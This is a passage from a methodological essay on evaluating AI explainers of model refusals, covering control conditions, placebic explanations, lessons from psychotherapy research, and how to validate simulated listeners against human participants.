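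The figures overlap, since they sum to 21 points but live conversation beats no explanation by only 16. The facts add 8 points on a page (58 − 50) and 12 in a conversation (66 − 54), so 4 points appear only when facts and conversation are combined. Subtracting scores cannot determine whether those 4 points should be attributed to the content or to the conversation.

Psychotherapy researchers have tried to divide up such a total anyway. In a popular pie chart from 1992, common factors account for 30 percent of patients' improvement and specific techniques for 15 percent. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that no empirical evidence supports these percentages. They also describe a meta-analysis that estimated shares by subtraction. Improvement in control groups made up about a third of the total, the extra improvement with supportive counselling about half, and the further advantage of specific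 therapies the remaining 17 percent. They advise great caution about these figures too, partly because the 17 percent depended heavily on which therapy the researchers favoured.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tested three of the five conditions. About 375 people rated how strongly they believed a misconception about psychology after a dialogue with an AI that targeted the misconception, a neutral dialogue with an AI, or a textbook reading. Adjusted for earlier beliefs, ratings were 26.8 points lower after the textbook than after the neutral dialogue, and a further 9.8 points lower after the targeted dialogue (interval 3.0 to 16.5). Relative to the neutral dialogue, reading therefore lowered belief by about three-quarters as much as the targeted dialogue did. The remaining quarter measures the benefit of dialogue only if the textbook addressed the misconception just as directly.

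Combining two control groups makes a result harder to interpret. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans on the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. A dialogue with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with people who had either chatted about something irrelevant or read a fact sheet. In the refusal example, the same comparison would set 66 against the average of 54 and 58, for a gain of 10 points, which measures neither the value of the content (12) nor the advantage over a page of text (8).

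### The same facts on a page

A static text is a fair comparison only if it contains the same facts as the conversation. Suppose there are ten facts worth knowing about a model's refusals. A written page can list all ten, while a typical live conversation may cover only six. The page would then have an advantage unrelated to its format.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) compared an essay, a chat and a game about recycling or public transport. During each chat and game, the software recorded which of a set of target facts came up. The study analysed data from only 43 people, about seven for each combination of format and topic, so it is more useful for this method than for its comparison of formats. An evaluator with such records can isolate the effect of the format by giving each reader a page containing exactly the facts that one live listener heard, including any the explainer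 got wrong. To decide whether a conversation is worth offering, the evaluator should compare it with the best page a good writer can produce.

In their bike-rental experiment, Kruschel and colleagues compared a fixed page with a chat assistant and matched the two fairly well. They based the page on questions that people had often asked in a pretest and on topics the assistant was meant to cover. But the assistant could also query the prediction model about a particular case, so it had access to facts that the page lacked.

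The 42 participants first practised on sixteen cases with feedback. The assistant and the page were then removed, and everyone predicted rentals for new cases and answered two sets of eight questions:

| Outcome | Chat assistant | Fixed page | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted hourly rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | Model alone: 120.6 | 0.64 |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% | 47% | Chance: 20% | 0.63 |
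| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% | Chance: 17% | 0.55 |

None of these differences is significant, and the chat group's predictions were slightly worse. But if the groups were of equal size, a difference had to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, which would be very large for a change in the form of help. The interval for prediction error includes an advantage for the chat of almost 10 rentals, nearly half the margin by which participants beat the model.

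Low engagement makes the result even harder to interpret. If only a third of the chat group asked enough questions to benefit, a 15-point gain among them would raise the group's average by only 5 points. Comparing just those participants with everyone who had the page would not solve the problem, because more engaged people probably learn more from a page too. The evaluator could instead require everyone in the chat group to ask a minimum number of questions, as *Explanation Navigator* did.

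Kruschel and colleagues also had no group without assistance. All participants saw charts of the model's workings and got feedback, which may be why they beat the model. Equal scores for the two kinds of assistance could therefore mean that both helped or that neither did. The planned follow-up should show which, because it will vary the charts, feedback and assistance separately and include people who get no assistance.

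*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of explanation in a larger sample of 131 people, who were asked to plan a family's afternoon. They could choose from 19 activities and other goals, each worth points, but didn't have time for all of them. The best possible plan was worth 27 points. A planning program worked out which goals clashed, and people could ask it questions such as why a plan left out the sports match. One group chose questions from a menu and received answers from fixed templates. The other group typed questions or picked suggested ones, and a language model phrased the answers.

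The language-model group averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5. Based on the standard deviations, the interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to 1.8 points, so any advantage for the language model was probably no more than 0.4 standard deviations. This null result is therefore more informative than the bike-rental one. The language-model group still rated its explanations as significantly more helpful than the template group did.

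Fouilhé and colleagues say the study shows that people performed better with the language model, but the scores do not support this. They also report that people in the language-model group who asked more questions made better plans (a correlation of 0.33), which was not the case in the template group. The questions may have helped, but more motivated people may also have asked more and planned more carefully. The groups may also have differed in how much they learned about clashes. The language-model group asked an average of 11.4 questions per person, half the template group's 22.8, but one question could trigger several queries to the planning program, and their questions produced an average of nearly 42 queries per person.

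This study had no group without explanations either, because an earlier study had found that explanations of this kind were better than none. Using the earlier study's results as a baseline is risky because its participants may have had an easier task or more time. Subtracting their scores would then mix those differences with the effect of the explanations.

### Reading someone else's conversation

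The transcript condition keeps the facts and the back-and-forth but doesn't let the listener take part, which is likely to matter. In the theory Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe, two speakers establish together what they mean. One offers a description, and the other asks for a repeat or suggests a different wording until both are satisfied. Someone who overhears them can't do this and should understand less. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark cite an experiment by Schober and Clark (1989) that confirmed this.

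*INTERACT* (2024) tested something similar with language models as both teachers and students. Weaker students given transcripts from a stronger teacher and student did not reach comparable quiz scores, which suggests that good material alone does not replace asking one's own questions. Swapping a student's own conversation for one about an unrelated concept lowered the student's scores by 14 to 63 points, depending on the subject and on whether the student had also received a lesson. The students had therefore been using the content, though an irrelevant conversation could also have distracted them.

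The 5 points for live interaction in the refusal example may combine several benefits. Live listeners can ask about what they don't know and say when an answer confuses them. They also have to think to come up with questions. To test the benefit of asking about what they don't know, an evaluator can give some readers a transcript from a listener whose pre-test answers were similar to theirs. If these readers do better than readers given random transcripts, part of the benefit comes from questions that match gaps in knowledge.

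Some people may learn less from live interaction than from reading someone else's conversation. Omar asks broad questions and gets general answers, so he might learn more from Dana's conversation than from his own.

Transcripts can also help separate the quality of a conversation from the ability of the listener who took part in it. If twenty people read Dana's conversation and twenty others read Omar's, the readers' scores show which conversation was more informative, regardless of what Dana and Omar already knew. But how informative a conversation is still depends partly on the listener's questions, so comparing two explainers this way requires transcripts from many listeners to each. The analysis also needs a random effect for the transcript, because everyone who reads the same one is affected by the same strengths and weaknesses.

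### Conversations and explanations that say nothing

Researchers can make a control conversation uninformative by changing the subject, or by keeping the subject and telling listeners only what they already know, such as that the model declines harmful requests and tries to help with the rest. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI dialogues reduce conspiracy beliefs, had control participants talk with the AI about unrelated topics such as cats versus dogs. People who chat about cats don't spend fifteen minutes thinking about refusals, so the 12 points in the example include any effect of that thinking. An uninformative conversation about refusals would exclude that effect, but listeners are more likely to notice that they are learning nothing.

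Researchers call explanations that look informative but add nothing *placebic*. Shymanski and colleagues, in their experiment on when to claim Social Security, told one group that "filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative version said that this person would live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. Each of the three groups had 63 people, and the table gives their average error in years:

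| Explanation | Error in practice | Error in test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

On the main measure, whether the informative explanations had a significant advantage depended on the baseline. They beat the placebic explanations by 0.53 years (p = 0.0025), but their 0.35-year lead over no explanation was not significant (p = 0.07). On a second measure, the bonus that people earned for accuracy, the informative explanations beat both baselines.

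Shymanski and colleagues conclude that placebic explanations were equivalent to no explanation, because any difference was probably smaller than half a year. That margin is too wide, since the results are consistent with placebic explanations increasing errors by nearly half a year, which is more than informative explanations reduced them. If placebic explanations do some harm, perhaps by distracting people, subtracting the placebic group's score exaggerates the value of an explanation's content. An evaluator can check for this harm by including a group with no explanation, as Shymanski and colleagues did.

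Earlier experiments that Shymanski and colleagues review suggest that placebic explanations mainly affect attitudes. In an experiment by Eiband and colleagues, placebic explanations raised trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In one by Pias and colleagues, they made people agree with an AI classifier considerably more often. But Bingjie Liu found that they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. An evaluator who measured trust could easily conclude that an explanation's content hardly matters.

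Psychotherapy trials have long used placebo therapies, with mixed success. *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies* (Wampold, Mondin and colleagues, 1997) cites average effects of 0.82 standard deviations for therapy over no treatment, 0.48 for therapy over placebo and 0.42 for placebo over no treatment. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a placebo therapy achieves about half the benefit of a real one.

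However, patients and therapists may not believe in the placebo. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* argues that an adequate placebo has to reproduce the empathy, hope and plausible rationale of real therapy without its techniques, and that trials rarely achieve this. Therapists also know when they are delivering a sham treatment. If disbelief makes the placebo less effective, some of the 0.48 attributed to techniques is an effect of hope. *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale* adds that estimates of the specific effect have varied with how researchers designed the placebo.

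One reply is that even an imperfect placebo rules out more alternative explanations than the usual control, a waiting list. According to *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, a waiting list accounts for natural recovery and the effects of being in a study, but not for patients' expectation of benefit, and weaker controls like this produce larger effects.

Evaluators of explainers have an easier task. Professional pride doesn't affect how a model delivers an uninformative conversation, and listeners don't need to know that there are two versions. But a prompt that tells a model to reveal nothing about its refusals can make it evasive rather than friendly. The evaluator should ask listeners a few minutes into the conversation how much they expect to learn. If those in the uninformative condition expect less, the 12 points are partly due to the other listeners' higher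 expectations.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Comparing a whole explanation with an empty one doesn't show which part of the content caused the effect. To find that out, psychotherapy researchers run *component studies*, which compare a complete treatment with a version that has one component removed or added. An evaluator could likewise remove the quiz from an explainer's prompt and change nothing else.

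*Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?* (Ahn and Wampold, 2001) combined 27 such studies and found no significant difference between treatments with and without the component. Supporters of common factors see this as strong evidence for their view. Cuijpers and colleagues describe later reviews with less clear results. Among 66 studies, removing a component made no significant difference, but adding one helped slightly. In 16 studies of depression, complete treatments did better than reduced ones by 0.21 standard deviations.

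Cuijpers and colleagues reply that these studies are too weak to support either side. In the depression review, most comparisons had fewer than a tenth of the participants needed to detect the average effect, and only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias. Averaging over different components can also hide one that matters. Three of the studies added *behavioural activation*, which gets depressed patients to do more, to a therapy that addressed only their thoughts, and the combination worked better than that therapy alone.

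An evaluator who removes the quiz should expect a similarly small effect. Detecting 0.21 standard deviations with 80 percent power takes about 700 listeners.

*Just the Facts* applies the same logic to AI dialogues. Its variations include giving shorter answers with less information and telling participants in advance that the AI will try to change their minds. In an earlier version, with eight treatment arms and 1,297 participants, the effect on conspiracy beliefs persisted under most of the changes. The 2026 paper treats an unchanged effect as a sign that the missing ingredient was not necessary. That is correct if the study is large enough, but an unnecessary ingredient can still be effective. Suppose that listeners score 66 with both examples and a quiz, 65 with either one alone and 58 with neither. Removing either one lowers the score by only 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 8.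 The evaluator would discover this only by including a group that gets neither.

### Rivals that someone believes in

A comparison can also mislead because one side is too weak to succeed, as with the imitations of therapy that critics call "intent-to-fail" treatments. Wampold and colleagues therefore restricted their meta-analysis to *bona fide* therapies. Trained therapists had to deliver these therapies and tailor them to the patient, and the therapies needed a basis in psychology, such as a manual or an established approach.

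They collected 277 differences between pairs of such therapies and gave each difference a random sign, because the order of subtraction was arbitrary. If some therapies were better than others, there should have been more large differences, in either direction, than chance produces, but there were not (p = 0.94). Even when they counted every difference as positive, which inflates the average, the average was at most 0.21 standard deviations. The differences were no larger in recent studies, whose methods should have been better, or between therapies that experts rated as very dissimilar.

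The 0.21 is a limit on the average difference, so a few larger differences could exist among many that are close to zero. Cuijpers and colleagues mention a later meta-analysis in which EMDR, a trauma therapy that uses eye movements, outperformed cognitive behavioural therapy for post-traumatic stress by 0.43 standard deviations, although both are bona fide therapies. The interval around that estimate barely excludes zero. Wampold and colleagues anticipated such counterexamples and replied that among many comparisons, some will show large differences by chance. They also concede that most of the therapies were behavioural or cognitive, and that equal averages do not make therapies interchangeable for a given patient. *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* (Sanders, 2026) describes the claim that all therapies are equally effective as still controversial.

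Whoever is right, the restriction to bona fide rivals is worth copying, because a conversation that outperforms a page nobody would publish may still be no better than a good page.

Even a credible comparison condition can be at a disadvantage. In a trial of marital therapies that Wampold and colleagues recount, 3 percent of couples had divorced four years after insight-oriented therapy and 38 percent after behavioural therapy. Jacobson (1991) objected that the insight-oriented manual allowed a good deal of ordinary clinical sensitivity that the behavioural manual did not mention. The same problem arises if a developer tells one explainer to be patient and check for understanding, and gives the other only a list of facts.

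Researchers may give their favourite therapy more sessions or better-trained therapists. Such imbalances may explain part of the correlation between researchers' preferences, known as *researcher allegiance*, and results. That correlation is 0.26, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations, more than therapy's average advantage over placebo.

The correlation could also arise because researchers come to prefer therapies that work. Cuijpers and colleagues note some evidence that allegiance is associated with a high risk of bias, so it may do little harm in well-run trials. Wampold and colleagues argue that allegiance should make therapies look more different than they are, which would make their finding of almost no difference more convincing.

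Having the same therapists deliver both treatments does not solve the problem, because they may prefer one of the two, as Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013) warn in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?* Running both conditions on one model removes that risk, but the developer who writes the prompts can still favour one condition unintentionally, for example by revising the conversational prompt forty times and writing the static text in an afternoon. It would be fairer to revise both the same number of times and to have the static text written by someone who expects it to do better.

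## Using standardised and simulated listeners

The designs described so far let listeners vary, then average out or estimate the variation. An evaluator can also remove it by giving every explainer the same listener, either a recording or a simulation that restarts each time.

### Therapists and recorded clients

Psychotherapy researchers have built a test of this kind. In *Therapist Effects*, Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009) showed 25 therapists at a university counselling centre the same eight short videos, in which actors re-enacted scenes from real sessions with difficult clients. One client was angry ("You can't help me"), one withdrawn, one confused and yielding, and one blaming. The therapists answered aloud at set moments, as if they were in the session. Two clinicians who did not know the therapists' identities then rated the recorded answers on ten items, such as warmth, empathy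 and persuasiveness.

The researchers compared these ratings with the progress of 1,141 clients the therapists saw at the centre. Clients filled in a distress questionnaire before each session, and their scores fell by about one point per session on average. Scores fell faster for clients of therapists with higher ratings, and the correlation between a therapist's rating and their clients' average rate of improvement was 0.47. Clients of a therapist one standard deviation above average on the test improved by about 0.14 points more per session, or 1.2 points over an average course of nine sessions. This difference is small for any one client, since the questionnaire's threshold for reliable change is 14 points. Therapists' own ratings of their social skills did not predict progress.

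The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. The correlation is based on 24 therapists, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.73. After seeing the results, the researchers left out a 25th therapist, whose clients had improved least. About three-quarters of the session data also predated the test, so success with real clients may have made some therapists more confident with the recorded ones.

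In *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, Anderson, Crowley and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial in which they first measured interpersonal skill. From 56 doctoral students who applied, they chose 23 with high or low skill to act as therapists. Eleven were training in clinical psychology, and the others came from fields such as biology and history. The researchers randomly assigned distressed undergraduates to the different kinds of therapist, and 45 completed the sessions.

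Clients of the high-skill therapists improved by 1.39 points per session, compared with 0.62 for clients of the low-skill therapists, while clinical training made no detectable difference. Part of the gap between the two skill groups may exist because the high-skill therapists' clients were about six points more distressed at the outset and so had more room to improve. From before treatment to just after it, they improved by 13 points more than the other clients, but their final scores were only 7 points better.

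The trial is better evidence for interpersonal skill than for the video test. The researchers selected therapists mainly with a questionnaire about the therapists' own social skills. The video ratings were not ready until several weeks later, and they mainly moved two therapists into the low-skill group. In a follow-up analysis, the questionnaire predicted clients' progress and the video ratings did not, which is the reverse of the 2009 result. Both findings are tentative because the trial had so few therapists, chosen from the two extremes.

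The method is easy to adapt to explainers. An evaluator could write eight difficult messages, such as Omar's broad question about refusals or a misconception stated with confidence, and send each one to every explainer twenty times. Raters would then score the answers without knowing which explainer wrote them. This keeps the listener the same for every explainer, and the repeats show how consistent each explainer is. But the messages stay the same even when an answer is confusing, and raters may reward fluent answers that teach nothing.

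### How a simulated listener works

A language model can play the listener, reacting to the explanation and taking the test afterwards. Kim and colleagues recommend such simulated listeners during development but still consider results with real people critical.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that a simulated learner is valid only if its designer specifies what it knows, what kinds of errors it makes and how instruction changes it. For a simulated Omar, the procedure might be:

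1. *Write the profile.* He knows that the model declines harmful requests, and he wrongly believes that it refuses whenever a weapon comes up. He asks short, broad questions and gives up a belief only after seeing a counterexample.
2. *Give the pre-test.* The simulator predicts refusals from the profile alone.
3. *Hold the conversation.* It questions the explainer for a fixed number of turns, without seeing the test or the explainer's prompt.
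4. *Give the final test.* It predicts the model's responses to new requests, with no access to the explainer.
5. *Reset.* The same profile starts again with the next explainer.

The evaluator has to decide how much of the conversation the simulator can access during the final test. The full transcript gives it perfect recall, which favours explainers that recite long lists of facts. A few lines of notes, which the simulator writes at the end of the conversation, are probably closer to what a person retains.

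Resetting the simulated Omar lets him learn the same concept from every explainer without carryover, and repeat each conversation often enough to separate pairing effects from chance. Simulated conversations are also cheaper. In *SimulatorArena* by Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), a maths tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with a simulated user. However, the results are precise only for simulated listeners, who may differ from people in ways that favour the wrong explainer.

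### Four failures and how to check for them

#### The simulator already knows the answer

A model that plays someone with a misconception still has all its own knowledge, and may use it in the test. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models the first part of real online maths lessons and compared the next message each model wrote with the student's actual message. When the student had made an error, models prompted in four different ways reproduced it only 1 to 3 percent of the time. Smaller models trained on such lessons reproduced it 5 to 8 percent of the time. A second real student might not often make the same error either, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem, but they show that prompting a model is a poor way to predict a particular person's mistakes.

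The pre-test is the main check on the simulator. If people with Omar's misconception get 30 percent of the misleading requests right and the simulator gets 80 percent, the simulator has little left to learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) also suggests comparing how long misconceptions persist in simulated and real learners. After a conversation that never mentions weapons, the simulated Omar should still get the weapon questions wrong.

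#### It shares the explainer's training

If the listener and explainer run on the same model, the listener can predict the explainer's refusals from what it would refuse itself, so even an empty explanation will seem to work. The choice of simulator also affects results in other settings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the same customer-service agent and changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent.

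Dou and colleagues checked five models for a bias towards their own answers when rating conversations and documents, and found none. But a model without this bias may still be good at predicting its own behaviour. Evaluators should therefore use listener models from at least two developers other than the explainer's, and check whether any explainer does unusually well with listeners from its own family.

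#### It varies less than people do

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 tasks. Of the people's messages, 29 percent were short and 15 percent were polite, compared with 1 percent and 49 percent of GPT-4o's. Testing explainers only on wordy, courteous listeners will not reveal which ones fail with terse listeners, and it will make the results look more certain than they are.

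Reading simulated conversations one at a time is a poor way to detect how they differ from real ones. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge gave simulated users a higher average score than the human reference text (0.85 versus 0.77), partly because the simulated users were more cooperative and wrote more. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) has simulated users repeat real users' tasks, then compares the two sets of conversations as a whole on eight features.

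For explainers, the most useful comparison is between the spread of test scores among simulated listeners and the spread among people. An evaluator can also count how often only one of two simulated listeners reaches the right answer when both work on the same problem with the same assistant. In Dou and colleagues' data, this happened in 12 of 34 such pairs of people working on maths problems. A thousand conversations from ten simulated profiles still represent only ten people, so the analysis needs a random effect for the profile.

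#### It agrees too readily

Zhou and colleagues' simulators tended to give all the relevant details at the start. When something went wrong, they politely tried another approach, whereas people complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators.

A simulated listener that believes whatever it is told learns as much from a bare assertion as from a convincing example, so an explainer that quizzes listeners and corrects their mistakes will seem no better than one that only makes assertions. To check for this, the evaluator can script one explainer that makes some false claims and another that says nothing new, then see whether simulated listeners change their predictions as often as people do.

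A better prompt may not fix these faults. When Zhou and colleagues prompted one simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some features of its messages became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

### Agreement between a model judge and people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, language models took the same kind of prediction test as the 28 volunteers. On the questions that people answered, the model judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs 60.1 percent of the time without explanations and 59.1 percent with them. If both answer yes about half the time, they would agree on 50 percent of questions by chance, so 60 percent is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two people would also disagree on some questions, so the fair standard for a model is how often people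 agree with each other.

Explanations raised average accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger model judge and 30 for a weaker one, compared with 2 points for people. This difference is partly an artefact, because the model judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. With GPT-4's explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about two points on average, though some figures in the published table are inconsistent. Most of its gain therefore came from declining less often. An evaluator should require both simulated and human listeners to answer every question.

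A judge could agree with people on 90 percent of individual questions and still rank the worse of two explainers higher when they are five points apart.

### Whether simulators rank systems correctly

The customer-service studies provide little evidence about rankings, because each used mainly one agent to compare people with simulators. If simulators raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the ranking would stay the same.

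Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that the error is less uniform. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39 percent of American participants. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31 percent. Some of the second difference is expected, because tasks chosen for five failures in a row will usually go better next time with any user. The error also varied by dialect. Across difficulty levels, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator that works for one group of listeners therefore needs to be checked separately for another.

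Dou and colleagues compared nine assistants, collecting 909 conversations with 107 people. They then correlated people's ratings with those from simulated conversations, grouping the ratings by assistant and by difficulty or type of document. Giving the simulator a profile of the real user raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents.

The simulator is probably less accurate than these correlations suggest, because the researchers extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce. If a profile describes someone as struggling or often asking for clarification, part of the reason may be that the assistant explained badly. Evaluators can avoid this problem by basing profiles on a pre-test or on conversations with other models.

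The assistants also differed greatly in quality, which makes them easier to rank. People rated most of them about equally for writing documents, and only the small Phi-3 models stood out. When Dou and colleagues later used simulated users to rate 18 assistants on this task, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 and the other scored 5.57. A simulator that can identify the one weak assistant may be useless for ranking the rest.

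Training a simulator may help more than prompting it. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators rated Dou and colleagues' conversations more like people did than prompted simulators did, at every model size. But real people had already held those conversations, so the ratings don't test whether the simulators can hold a realistic conversation themselves.

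### A validation rule

None of these studies tested whether simulators rank explainers by how well people learn to predict a model. An evaluator who wants to rely on a simulator therefore has to test it on that task:

- Choose at least six explainers, including some that are close in quality.
- Test all of them on people and on simulated listeners, with the same questions.
- Use the simulator to screen explainers only if its ranking closely matches people's, for example with a rank correlation of at least 0.8.
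- Take the spread of scores from people when planning a study.
- Base the final claim on people who took no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose that 50 people and 200 simulated listeners question each of six explainers and then predict refusals on a 40-question test. The evaluator tries two simulators, and the average scores in percent are:

| | People | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
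| Explainer A | 70 | 84 | 61 |
| Explainer B | 66 | 83 | 64 |
| Explainer C | 64 | 79 | 59 |
| Explainer D | 61 | 80 | 66 |
| Explainer E | 58 | 76 | 60 |
| Explainer F | 53 | 74 | 62 |
| Average | 62 | 79 | 62 |
| Standard deviation among listeners | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 0.94 | −0.03 |

Simulator Y's ranking is worthless, although its scores look more human than X's, with the same average as people's and nearly the same spread. Simulator X's scores are far too high and vary too little, but its ranking differs from people's only in reversing C and D. People's averages for those two differ by 3 points with a standard error of 3, so X may have them in the right order. A random ranking of six explainers would match people's ranking this well less than 1 percent of the time. With only three explainers, a random ranking would match perfectly one time in six.

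Simulator X is therefore good enough for screening, but not for planning the final study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two explainers, the evaluator needs 2 × 7.84 × (15/6)² = 98 people per explainer. Replacing the 15 with the simulator's standard deviation of 8 would give 28 people per explainer, but a study of that size would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

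Suppose the evaluator uses simulator X to screen 40 new prompts, with 200 conversations each, and then compares the best one with the ordinary prompt on 98 new people per prompt. The new people are essential because the best prompt's lead in the screening is probably due in part to luck and to quirks of the simulator that people don't share. The evaluator should also repeat the validation if the winning prompt works very differently from the six explainers in the table.

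At Dou and colleagues' prices, the validation with people would cost about $1,600, the screening $720 and the final comparison $1,040, or roughly $3,400 in total. Testing all 40 prompts on 50 people each would cost about $10,700. But an evaluator with only two explainers to compare would not need the simulator, since the final comparison alone would be enough, at $1,040.
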